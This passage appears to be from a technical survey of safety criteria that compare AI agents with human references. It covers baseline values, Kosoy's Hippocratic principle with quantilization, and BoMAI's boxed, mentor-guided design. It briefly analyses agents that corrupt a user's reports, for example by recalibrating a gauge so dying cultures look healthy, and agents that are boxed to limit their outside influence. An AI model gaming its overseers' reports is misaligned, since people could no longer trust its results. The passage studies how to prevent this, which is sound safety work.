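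They calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose opposite edges join. One square is the best and another the worst, and the designer's prior makes every square equally likely to be either. The reward is close to 1 near the best square, close to −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both. By the time the agent becomes available, people have already brought the state fairly near the best square. Without the agent, they move it one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no normalizing factor, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would continue to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a sequence of squares chosen without regard to the reward is as likely to be near the worst square as near the best.

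For η = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.8 = 3.9. An agent worth 5 would lose 36 per cent of the distance, which makes it detrimental but not 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that always chooses "stay" keeps the starting position but gives up the later improvements, so it is worth about 4.1. It loses 47 per cent of the distance and is just short of 0.5-catastrophic, although it never makes the state worse than it was when the agent arrived. An agent that does nothing is very different here from having no agent, because its presence stops the work that people would have done. A person who knew the best square and used the agent's controls to go straight there would beat the baseline, since without the agent the state sometimes stays where it is.

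In the laboratory example, the technician's baseline value without normalization is 7. If a laboratory in an arbitrary condition would produce no usable batches, the orthogonal value is 0 and the threshold for η = 0.5 is 3.5. A program that earns 0.6 a day has a value of 6, so it loses one seventh of the distance between the baseline and orthogonal values. The program that matched the technician for two days and then let in a contamination has a value of 2.14 (0.214 on the normalized scale), so it loses 69 per cent of that distance.

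Marklund and colleagues reject several more familiar references. Most definitions of regret use the best-case value, which is what an agent could achieve if it knew the environment and the reward function. An agent can fall well below this value and still leave the world better than it would have been without the agent, so the designer can't tell from the shortfall whether deployment did any harm. The worst-case value is what a capable agent would achieve if it deliberately pursued the opposite of the designer's aims. Marklund and colleagues consider this too low because they are concerned with agents that cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing something else. People who clear a rainforest harm its animals without trying to, but deliberate torture would be worse for the animals. If the worst case were the bottom of the scale, such by-product disasters could look moderate.

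Random actions are another common zero point, often on a scale where human performance is 1. But how bad they are depends on the environment. In Minecraft, a player pressing keys at random would hardly affect an existing city, so the result would be slightly below the baseline. In an environment where a few wrong moves wreck everything, the result could be close to the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues also abandoned an earlier idea, the value of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, because that value depends on what the agent would end up doing, which isn't obvious.

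Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would intuitively call a position on their grid a catastrophe, and use Minecraft to argue that the orthogonal value deserves the name. Their version of the game has a billion cells, each with one of 440 kinds of block. A program of about twelve symbols can describe the uniform distribution over all arrangements, and a typical arrangement drawn from it contains no buildings. A program that short could hardly describe a city that the designer either wants or detests, so the orthogonal value should be far below that of the existing city and far above the worst case. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. It would fail in a language built so that the designer's ideal city had the shortest description, although Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

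### The human as a policy

The baseline value requires only a description of how the world develops without the agent. The other references treat the human as a policy, which assumes more about people than is apparent from the notation.

It first assumes that the human's rule for choosing actions is fixed. Cohen and colleagues let the rule depend on the whole history, so the technician may become more cautious after a contamination, or tire as the year goes on. But a course she took on her day off can't change her methods, unless the rule already includes that change as a random possibility. Plaut and colleagues use a narrower rule, in which the mentor's action depends only on the current state, so the mentor gives the same answer every time the agent asks in that state, even if the previous answer turned out badly.

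The rule must also cover histories that the human would never have produced. A technician who always closes the gas valve before opening the incubator may have a safe routine. If she takes over from a program that has left the valve open, the same routine might cause an explosion. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this issue for their own safety guarantee, which assumes that the mentors never cause the harmful event. They note that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and that researchers still have to study how feasible the assumption is in that situation.

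Finally, the human and the agent must have the same observations and available actions. The previous section's argument that a program could match the technician from the first day by following her policy relies on this. The argument fails if she knows something about the laboratory that the program can't observe.

### Private information

Suppose each day's delivery of the supplier's new serum is equally likely to be good or bad. A batch grown with the new serum yields 0.9 on a good day and 0.1 on a bad day, while the standard serum always yields 0.7. The technician calls the supplier every morning and uses the new serum only when it is good, so she averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8 a day. The program can't call the supplier. It averages 0.7 with the standard serum and 0.5 with the new one, so it can't average more than 0.7 however long it learns. The head of the laboratory could give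 the program access to the supplier's reports, or lower the reference to what the technician would average without them.

The technician's records could also mislead the program. They show an average of 0.9 on days with the new serum, so a program that relied on this figure would use the new serum every day and earn 0.5.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines a different error, which arises when an agent imitates an expert who has private information. In its simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. An agent learns to predict the expert's behaviour from records that don't mention where the prize was. It predicts well, because once the expert has chosen a box, the agent can correctly infer that the prize is in it.

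Now the agent has to choose for itself. Its model of the expert assigns probability 0.5 to each box, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the true probability is still 0.5. If the reward is 1 for the prize and −1 for the frog, the agent expects 1, as the expert would, but earns 0 on average.

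Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, and show that it can persist even when the agent receives feedback. They use a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights of 0.2 and happens to pull arm 3. If it treats this as the expert's choice, the weight on arm 3 being the best rises to

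0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

before the machine has paid anything. If the arm then pays nothing, the weight falls to 0.33, which is still higher than at the start. An agent that had learned only from the missing payout would have reduced the weight from 0.2 to 0.08. In three simulations of twenty rounds, the deluded agent settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention. The agent chose it without the expert's knowledge, so the action is no evidence of what the expert knew, and the agent updates its weights only on the results. In the three simulations that Ortega and colleagues ran with this rule, the agent tried more arms early on and then mostly pulled the best one. The rule amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible value of the hidden information according to its current weights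 and acts as the expert would if that value were true. Under broad conditions the agent's behaviour approaches the expert's, but the agent has to discover what the expert knew from the beginning. It can do this with a slot machine whose best arm never changes, but not with the serum, because the supplier's news is different every morning and yesterday's results don't help.

If an expert knew something that is hidden from the agent, records of what the expert did may not be enough to train the agent, however many there are. Once the agent departs from what the expert did in a record, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to another record that begins with the agent's action doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden information may have been different in that record. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by having an expert who knows the hidden information show, at each training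 step, what she would have done in the agent's position. They consider learning from records alone an open problem without further assumptions about what is hidden. They expect little harm from using only records where the agent's observations soon reveal the hidden information, and none where nothing relevant is hidden.

### The human as an opponent

Ismail instead uses the human as an opponent in a game. The human and the program play it repeatedly and swap roles, since a game may favour one side. One player outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher for any number of repetitions. A program is superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts don't judge its strategy to be below average in any game.

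Ismail assumes that the human can read the program's code, choose the best response to it, and depart from any prediction the program makes, so this human isn't a fixed policy. Ismail argues that no superhuman program can exist under these assumptions. The argument uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop, and continuing increases both the total payoff and the other player's share. If both players always respond optimally to each other, the first player stops at once. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people continue and earn far more.

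In a game with ten turns, a program that moves first and stops immediately with probability above 0.75 has an expected payoff below 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5, which Ismail counts as below average. A superhuman program must therefore continue reasonably often. But a human who has read its code can then stop at the most profitable moment and earn more than the program, so the program fails the second condition.

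The result depends on comparing the two players' payoffs. Suppose a long game ends with 9 for the program and 11 for the human. The human has outperformed the program, but a person in the program's seat who stopped on the first turn would have earned only 2, so by the standard of expected reward the program has done much better than that person. Ismail's definition also allows no exceptions, so one centipede game disqualifies a program that wins at everything else. Ismail accepts that a superhuman program may exist if the human can't read its code and has to guess its strategy.

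## Choosing whose uncertainty to average over

Once the head of the laboratory has chosen a human reference, she can compare the program's value with it in any laboratory she can describe. She doesn't know which description fits her own, so she must also decide whether to average over the descriptions and, if so, whose probabilities to use.

Suppose the program replaces the old culture medium with a new one on the first day and never goes back. In laboratory A the new medium suits the cells, and the program earns 0.8 a day. In laboratory B the new medium kills the only stock of cells, and the program earns 0 forever. The technician keeps the old medium and earns 0.6 a day in both. If w is the weight on A, the program averages 0.8w, so it passes with a weight of 0.9 (averaging 0.72) and fails with a weight of 0.5 (averaging 0.4). The break-even weight is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so two people will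 disagree about the program whenever one gives A more than 0.75 and the other gives it less.

The average shortfall can be small even when the shortfall in one laboratory is large. The program's shortfall, which counts as zero when the program is ahead, is 0 in laboratory A and 0.6 in laboratory B. With a weight of 0.9 on A, the expected shortfall is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The table assumes that the program's prior gives A a weight of 0.9, the engineer who designed the program gives A 0.5, and the technician who would work with the program gives A 0.8.

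| Criterion | Weight on A | Program | Technician | Expected shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's prior | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.06 | Passes |
| Designer's prior | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Fails |
| User's beliefs | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Passes |
| True environment, if it is A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | Passes |
| True environment, if it is B | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails |
| Worst case over A and B | none | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails |

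### A test set by the agent's own prior

If the program is Bayes-optimal, its own prior can never fail it, because the human's policy is one of those that it matches or beats in the mixture:

V(agent, mixture) = max over all policies π of V(π, mixture) ≥ V(human, mixture)

This holds for any prior. A Bayes-optimal program that assigns probability 0.9 to laboratory A switches to the new medium, has an expected value of 0.72 and passes. One that assigns probability 0.5 to A keeps the old medium, has an expected value of 0.6 and also passes. Neither result depends on which laboratory the program is actually in, so the first program passes even if it is in B and the new medium has killed the cells.

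A program still passes if one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors keeps it on a poor routine. Under that prior, a human who departs from the routine on the first day has a lower expected reward than the program, whatever she would actually earn.

The argument applies only if the agent could carry out the human's policy. If a technician phones the supplier every morning and the program can't, the technician's policy may have a higher value in the mixture than any policy available to the program. A program can also fail the test if it only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. The test can therefore reveal poor planning or missing information, but not a bad prior.

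### The designer's prior

Marklund and colleagues reject the agent's prior as a standard because they see it as a component that the designer chose and that helps produce the agent's behaviour, so the evaluation should judge it too. An engineer may give the program a weight of 0.9 on A because optimistic programs try more things, even though the engineer believes the true probability is 0.5. Marklund and colleagues want to analyse when misaligned agents cause catastrophes, so they evaluate the agent by the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

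Marklund and colleagues distinguish two sources of the designer's uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of facts, such as whether the new medium kills the cells. Specification uncertainty remains even when the designer has all the facts, because writing them down as a program takes time and effort. The engineer may recognize a usable batch when he sees one but be unable to say in advance which of a thousand possible reward functions matches his judgement. Marklund and colleagues attribute all uncertainty about the reward function to specification uncertainty, because they assume that people could specify their own preferences given enough time.

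They also treat the agent's policy as random, because what the designer knows will influence the agent he builds. Suppose the engineer plans to test the new medium on a spare flask and build a program that uses it only if the cells survive. If the test is fully reliable, he will build a program that scores 0.8 if the laboratory is A and one that scores 0.6 if it is B. With equal weights the average is 0.7, so the plan passes. The program that uses the new medium would average only 0.4 across both laboratories with the same weights, because that calculation leaves out the test result that led the engineer to build it. Performance in this sense is a property of the design process, judged before the designer starts work.

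If we average over the designer's prior instead of the agent's, the agent is no longer guaranteed to pass, but the weights can still be wrong. A dangerous program can pass if the designer is overconfident, just as it can when the agent's prior is overconfident.

### The user's beliefs and the true environment

There is also a case for using the technician's beliefs, because she will have to live with the result and may know the cells better than the engineer does. If the two disagree, new evidence can bring them to the same verdict even though their weights still differ. Suppose a supplier's report is four times as likely in A as in B. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds on A by four, so the engineer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the technician's from 0.8 to 0.94. Both weights are now above 0.75, so both people would accept the program.

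The head of the laboratory cares about the true environment, but success there can be a matter of luck. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which a questioner has twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes receives the note. After twelve rounds, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

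The dim player does better in the true environment, but Legg and Hutter consider "yes" the more intelligent answer because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew. An average over possible environments is therefore suitable for judging how well an agent decides, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to live in one particular environment.

### The worst case over a set

Nobody can check the true environment beforehand, but a guarantee for every environment on a list covers it if the list is complete. The requirement is then

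min over all ν on the list of [ V(agent, ν) − V(human, ν) ] ≥ 0

In the example the differences are +0.2 in A and −0.6 in B, so the program fails however unlikely B may be.

We have to subtract the technician's score from the program's in each laboratory before taking the minimum across laboratories. Suppose the technician earns 0.3 in one laboratory and 0.9 in another, while the program earns 0.5 in both. The program's worst result is better than the technician's, but comparing only those two results would miss that the program falls 0.4 behind her in the second laboratory.

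This criterion requires agreement on the list of environments, but not on their weights. If the list contains every computable environment, only a program that acts exactly like the technician can pass. If the two differ anywhere, the list includes a buddy environment, of the kind that made every policy Pareto optimal, in which the technician does better. Algorithms that compare an agent with a baseline in the worst case therefore use a restricted set of environments, such as those that fit the available data.

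### Universal intelligence as a ranking

Legg and Hutter propose weights that belong neither to the agent nor to any person. They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit replaces discounting, so V is the plain expected sum of rewards. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight.

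The definition allows anything to produce the actions, including, as Legg and Hutter mention, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. In principle, it can therefore rank a person and a program on the same scale, though no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI has the highest possible score because, as in the self-set test, it maximizes expected reward under the same prior that is used to score it.

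Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. The razor may be good advice for someone with no other information, but the head of the laboratory knows a lot about cells, and a short description of laboratory A is hardly evidence that the new medium is harmless.

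The measure also gives most of its weight to environments unlike any laboratory. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine nearly all of an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment with a complexity of 100 has a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). If the laboratory takes more than 100 bits to describe, a program could ruin every batch there with almost no effect on its score.

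*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, any such weighted average equals performance in one suitably constructed environment, up to a constant factor. For laboratories A and B, this environment could be a single laboratory that is randomly set at the start to behave like A, with probability 0.9, or like B, with probability 0.1. The program would average 0.72 in it. Ranking agents by average performance therefore amounts to choosing one environment to test them in.

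That choice depends on the reference machine. Considering only the contributions of A and B, the program scores at least as high as the technician if A has at least three times the weight of B. A's shortest description must then be at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits shorter than B's, which means at least two bits because descriptions come in whole bits. With a two-bit difference, A has 0.8 of their combined weight and the program scores 0.64 to the technician's 0.60, whereas with a one-bit difference A has two thirds of the weight and the program scores only 0.53.

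Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a constant to the length of any description. This constant is the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. They expect it to be small for reasonable machines, but a change of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

Leike and Hutter show how far such reversals can go. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to 1 forever. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over all the others. AIXI, still using its original machine, then scores at most 0.01, while a human who starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Swapping the rewards for their first actions gives AIXI the high score and the human the low one. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can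 come as close as desired to the highest score on some machine.

Requiring that a machine be able to imitate an ordinary machine with a short program doesn't exclude such machines, because one that implements a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the original. Leike and Hutter object that even if a short translation in the opposite direction were also required, someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines by how easily each machine simulates the others. It failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

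The measure is still useful for comparing agents under stated assumptions. But we need to name the machine when we claim that the program is more intelligent than the human, just as we need to give the weights when we claim that it passes on average.

### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a criterion she called the Hippocratic principle. Informally, an AI shouldn't be expected, according to the user's beliefs, to make things worse than if the user handled them alone. If someone who already has such an AI is choosing between running it and continuing to think about better designs without it, then by their own beliefs, running it is at least as good in expectation.

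Kosoy's formula requires, for every stopping event T,

E over υ ~ ζ of [ ( E_user[V_υ(T)] − E_AI[V_υ(T)] )⁺ ] ≤ ε

The terms have the following meanings.

- υ is a universe, a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds, how the user acts and how much she values each state.
- ζ is the AI's prior over universes.
- T is the event at which someone measures the outcome. It may be a date or an occurrence, such as the first alarm, as long as it happens with probability 1 under any policy.
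- V_υ(T) is the value of the state at T from the user's point of view.
- E_user and E_AI are averages over chance within one universe, with the user acting alone and with the AI's policy in place.
- (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it turns a difference into a shortfall.
- ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose V is the daily yield that the laboratory can sustain from T onwards, and the AI's prior gives A a weight of 0.9. After the change of medium, the left side equals 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.05 the program fails, although it is Bayes-optimal for that prior. The plus sign means that only shortfalls count, so no gain in A, however large, can offset ruining the laboratory in B. Without it, the gain of 0.2 in A would outweigh the loss of 0.6 in B, and the program would come out 0.12 ahead.

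Gains can still offset losses within a single universe. Suppose the AI has only one hypothesis, in which the new medium works with probability 0.9 and kills the cells with probability 0.1. The program then averages 0.72, so its shortfall is 0 and it passes. The outcomes have the same probabilities as before, so the plain average is still 0.72. But the Hippocratic principle also depends on how the prior divides those outcomes into universes, which is a modelling choice.

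The requirement covers every T because someone may need to stop the AI at any time. Suppose the program dismantles the incubators on day 5 and finishes rebuilding them on day 10, after which the laboratory can sustain 0.8 a day. Until then, the technician could get only 0.2 a day from what is left. A measurement on day 10 shows no shortfall, but one on day 7 shows a shortfall of 0.4. If the head of the laboratory had to switch the program off on day 7, she would be left with dismantled incubators. The requirement therefore excludes some good plans that make things worse before making them better.

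The informal statement uses the user's beliefs, which the argument for running the AI depends on, while the formula averages over the AI's prior. Shortfalls are never negative, so if the user's weight on each universe is at most c times the AI's weight, the expected shortfall by her beliefs is at most c × ε. In the example, the engineer's weight on B is 0.5, five times the AI's 0.1, and the expected shortfall by his beliefs is 0.30, five times the 0.06 under the AI's prior. The same reasoning limits the shortfall in the true universe to ε divided by the AI's weight on it. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is useful only when ε is very small.

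As in Kosoy's earlier setup, the AI can delegate to the user at any step. An AI that always delegates does what the user would have done, so its shortfall is zero in every universe and for every T, which satisfies the formula. Marklund and colleagues discuss this agent's expected performance as a reference value closely related to their own baseline value, which assumes that nobody deploys an agent.

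The two references differ if the technician earns less using the program's controls than working by hand. If the AI always delegated, she would then earn less each day than she would by hand, but the formula would show no shortfall. The formula matches the informal principle only if the user would have worked through the same channels anyway.

### Doing better than delegation by quantilizing

Always delegating is safe but useless, so Kosoy also outlined how an AI could improve on the user while satisfying the principle. The outline relies on quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the idea as Jessica Taylor's response to agents that maximize an incomplete objective. Its example is an agent that tries to make money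 on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

In Kosoy's protocol, the user regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail at her task by various times if she continues alone. The AI learns to predict both her behaviour and her future reports. It then considers short courses of action she might take and ranks them by the chance of success it predicts she would report afterwards. It chooses at random from the top fraction, in proportion to how likely she was to take each one.

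Some courses of action corrupt the report. Suppose the technician might recalibrate a gauge in a way that makes every culture look healthy. She would then report excellent prospects while the cells died. An AI that maximized her report would recalibrate the gauge every time, even if she would almost never do so. Kosoy counts any corruption as failure at the task.

Choosing from the top fifth makes any course of action at most five times as likely as it is under the technician's own policy. If her own behaviour leads to corruption with probability 0.01, the probability of corruption under the AI is therefore at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the AI chose from the top hundredth instead, the limit would be 1, which offers no protection. A similar method draws five courses of action from her policy and takes the best. The probability that at least one of the five is corrupt is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049.

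The AI then has to check that the gain is worth the added risk. Suppose the technician has a 60 per cent chance of establishing a new cell line on her own, and a week of quantilizing carries at most a 5 per cent chance of corruption. Even if that chance is the full 5 per cent, the AI's help is an improvement if it raises her chance of success in the uncorrupted cases above 0.60/0.95, or about 63.2 per cent.

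The time limit matters because people mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. An early summary of the protocol based its figure of 1 per cent on a user who was 99 per cent sure of eventual success. If her probability of failure were instead 0.9, the same calculation would give a useless limit of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The corrected account requires only that she be 99 per cent sure of not failing within a short period, such as the next hour. The AI quantilizes for that period, she reports again, and it can repeat the procedure from the new position.

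The risk accumulates over repeated rounds. Ten weeks at the full 5 per cent would leave a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 59.9 per cent chance of avoiding corruption, which is below the 60 per cent she started with. To avoid this, the AI would have to choose from a larger fraction or act in periods when she is less likely to fail. The limit also assumes that her reports are well calibrated. If the true chance of corruption is 3 per cent when she thinks it is 1 per cent, the limit when choosing from the top fifth is 15 per cent rather than 5.

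A critic used chess to raise another objection. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that many people consider bad, so an AI that is only allowed to pass through positions its user considers good might never reach that level. The critic conceded that a program could restrict itself to moves that people recognize as good and still beat everyone. But people might misjudge why those moves were good, and such errors could be common for the strongest moves.

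Kosoy replied that a user deciding whether to run an AI has to rely on their own beliefs, because that is what acting rationally means. The user can still trust a move they don't understand if they know where it came from, such as an exhaustive search of the game. In her version of the chess example, the AI repeatedly finds a short sequence of moves to a position that the user judges to be good but would have needed luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, the AI therefore plays well above the user's level.

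Kosoy accepted that an AI would be stronger without this constraint, and that a constrained AI might therefore be unable to compete with an unconstrained one with bad goals. The lost strength is not a failure under a standard that requires only performance at least as good as the user's. Kosoy presented quantilization only as a proof that the principle is achievable. Her AI maximizes the user's expected utility subject to the Hippocratic constraint, and it may find better ways to do this than quantilization.

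## Proving that an agent reaches the human's level in the limit

The Hippocratic principle averages shortfalls over a prior, so an agent can satisfy it and still do worse than the technician in the laboratory where it runs. The head of the laboratory would prefer a guarantee for that laboratory, even though nobody can describe the laboratory in advance. Researchers have proved such guarantees for three theoretical agents that sometimes hand control to a human mentor. In the limit, each agent's value in the true environment is at least the mentor's, and the agent rarely hands over control.

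### How BoMAI chooses its actions

Cohen and colleagues call their agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Boxed" refers to the sealed room that contains the computer and its operator. "Myopic" means that the agent counts only the rewards of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. The room matters for a separate safety theorem. Under an assumption about how much memory world-models need, BoMAI very probably ends up planning with models in which influencing the outside world can't raise its reward. The comparison with the human doesn't depend on the room, so it would also hold if BoMAI ran the cell culture laboratory.

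BoMAI starts with a list of possible environments (world-models) and a list of policies the mentor might follow, and gives every entry a positive prior weight. It updates the world-model weights using all observations and rewards, but updates the mentor-policy weights using only the actions the mentor chose. At the start of each episode, BoMAI does the following.

1. It selects the world-model with the highest posterior weight.
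2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward for the episode in that world-model.
3. It calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for the whole episode.
4. It hands the episode to the mentor with a probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise follows its own policy until the episode ends.

A Bayes-optimal agent would average over all world-models in the second step. BoMAI uses only one, so a model with a weight of 0.6 completely determines its plan.

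The third step uses expected information gain. If an episode changes the weight of a pair (one world-model and one mentor policy) from w to w′, the information gain is the sum of w′ × log(w′/w) over all pairs. The expected gain, IG, averages this over everything that might happen in the episode, according to BoMAI's current weights. The probability of handing over is

p = min{1, η × IG}

where η is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

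Suppose an episode lasts one day and BoMAI gives weight 0.6 to the laboratory being tolerant and 0.4 to it being fragile. The new procedure succeeds with probability 0.9 in a tolerant laboratory and 0.3 in a fragile one, while the standard procedure succeeds with probability 0.7 in either. BoMAI also considers the technician equally likely to be careful, always using the standard procedure, or bold, always using the new one. One day with her would reveal which she is, a gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If she is bold, the batch would also provide information about the laboratory, with an expected gain of 0.20. IG is therefore 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.79, and with η = 0.5 BoMAI lets her control the day with probability 0.40.

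Suppose the technician turns out to be careful. BoMAI now expects to learn nothing more from her, so it never hands over again. The tolerant laboratory is still its most probable world-model, so it tries the new procedure. If the first batch dies, the weight of the tolerant laboratory falls to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.34 ≈ 0.18, and BoMAI returns to the standard procedure. It never switches back, because the standard procedure gives the same results in both laboratories and so leaves the weights unchanged. Even in a tolerant laboratory, the first batch dies one time in ten. BoMAI then earns 0.7 a day forever when it could have earned 0.9, but it still matches the careful technician.

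### The Human-Level Intelligence theorem

The main result for BoMAI is

lim inf (i → ∞) of [ V(πᴮ, μ, h₍<i₎) − V(πʰ, μ, h₍<i₎) ] ≥ 0, with probability 1

The symbols have the following meanings.

- i is the number of the episode, and h₍<i₎ is the history of everything before it.
- μ is the true environment.
- πᴮ is BoMAI's behaviour, including its chance of handing over the episode, and πʰ is the mentor's policy.
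- V is the expected sum of rewards in episode i. If an episode is a five-day week, V is at most 5.
- lim inf, the lower limit, is the lowest level to which the difference keeps returning, however late we start looking.
- "With probability 1" refers to the histories that can arise when BoMAI acts in μ.

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than a given margin only finitely many times. An agent that always handed control to the mentor would meet this guarantee from the start, so the theorem is interesting only because BoMAI's probability of handing over control goes to zero.

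Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence because it holds regardless of which tasks earn the reward. They anticipate the objection that BoMAI includes a human mentor, so building one general intelligence requires another. They answer that many copies could share one mentor, since each needs the mentor less and less often. The designer could also dismiss the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, but would then lose the guarantee of further improvement. They also acknowledge that the operator's rewards encourage convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correct ones.

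### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from BoMAI, like Inq, having only a finite amount to learn. By its own probabilities, it can't expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior, −Σ w log w. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 for the laboratory and 0.69 for the technician, or 1.37 in total. In each episode, BoMAI hands over with probability p and then gains IG on average, so it expects to gain at least p × IG. Since p is at most η × IG, the expected gain is at least p²/η. The squares of the handover probabilities therefore have a finite expected sum.

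That expectation uses BoMAI's own probabilities, which may be wrong. But the true environment and the true mentor policy have weights w(μ) and w(πʰ) in the mixture, so the true expectation can exceed BoMAI's by at most a factor of 1/(w(μ) × w(πʰ)). This gives

E[ p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … ] ≤ η × entropy / ( w(μ) × w(πʰ) )

For a tolerant laboratory with a careful technician, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.37 / (0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3. Whenever the right-hand side is finite, p goes to zero with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the Limited Exploration theorem.

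The second theorem concerns BoMAI's predictions of what would happen under the mentor's policy. Its proof first shows that the weight of the true model doesn't approach zero. Suppose the laboratory is tolerant, so that the true model starts with a weight of 0.6, whose inverse is 1.67. After one batch grown with the new procedure, the inverse is 1.22 with probability 0.9 and 5.67 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 1.67. The inverse is a positive martingale, meaning a positive quantity whose expected next value always equals its current one, and so it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The weight of the true model therefore stays above some positive number z.

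Suppose that the most probable world-model and the true one differ by at least ε on the probability of some course of events under the mentor. At least one of them gives this course a probability of ε or more, so BoMAI gives it at least zε. If it happened, Bayes' rule would change the ratio of the two models' weights by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). BoMAI therefore expects to learn something from the mentor, and its probability of handing over is at least

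min{1, ½ × η × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))²}

Since p goes to zero, a disagreement of this size can occur only finitely often. BoMAI's predictions for the mentor's policy therefore become accurate, but nobody can tell from the handover rate when this has happened, because z is unknown. With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and z = 0.1, the expression is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the error could still be 0.1 when the handover probability is one in a million.

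The third theorem establishes the same accuracy for BoMAI's own policy. BoMAI constantly observes the results of its own behaviour, so the problem is one of sequence prediction. Cohen and colleagues use Hutter's 2009 result that the predictions of the most probable model approach the truth if the truth has positive prior weight. This result applies to BoMAI's behaviour as a whole, including handovers, but once p is below one half, the error for its own policy is at most twice the error for the whole.

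The last step compares the two policies. An episode can unfold in only finitely many ways and its total reward is limited, so accurate probabilities lead to accurate values. Suppose that in some late week BoMAI's estimates of both policies' values are within 0.05 of the truth, and that it estimates the value of its own policy at 3.50. BoMAI chose the policy with the highest value in its world-model, so its estimate for the technician's policy is at most 3.50. The true value of BoMAI's policy is therefore at least 3.45 and the true value of the technician's is at most 3.55, so BoMAI falls short by at most 0.10. The largest possible shortfall shrinks as the errors shrink.

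The proof does not cover policies that neither BoMAI nor the mentor follows, and predictions for those policies may stay wrong forever.

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Possible result without it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of environments includes the true one | Limits handovers and makes both sets of predictions accurate | BoMAI settles on a wrong world-model |
| The list of mentor policies includes the true one | Limits handovers and makes predictions for the mentor accurate | BoMAI sees no reason to consult the mentor |
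| The priors have finite entropy | Limits the information BoMAI can gain | Handovers may never die out |
| Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Turns accurate probabilities into accurate values | A small error about a rare but enormous reward makes the value badly wrong |
| Episodes have a fixed length | Lets one decision put the mentor in charge for the whole planning period | BoMAI may never see a long plan of the mentor's from start to finish |

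A designer can ensure finite entropy by choosing suitable weights. Weights proportional to 1/(n × (ln n)²) for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on are unsuitable, because they have a finite sum but infinite entropy. Prior support is harder to ensure, since it depends on facts about the laboratory and the technician that the designer may not know.

### When the truth is missing from the lists

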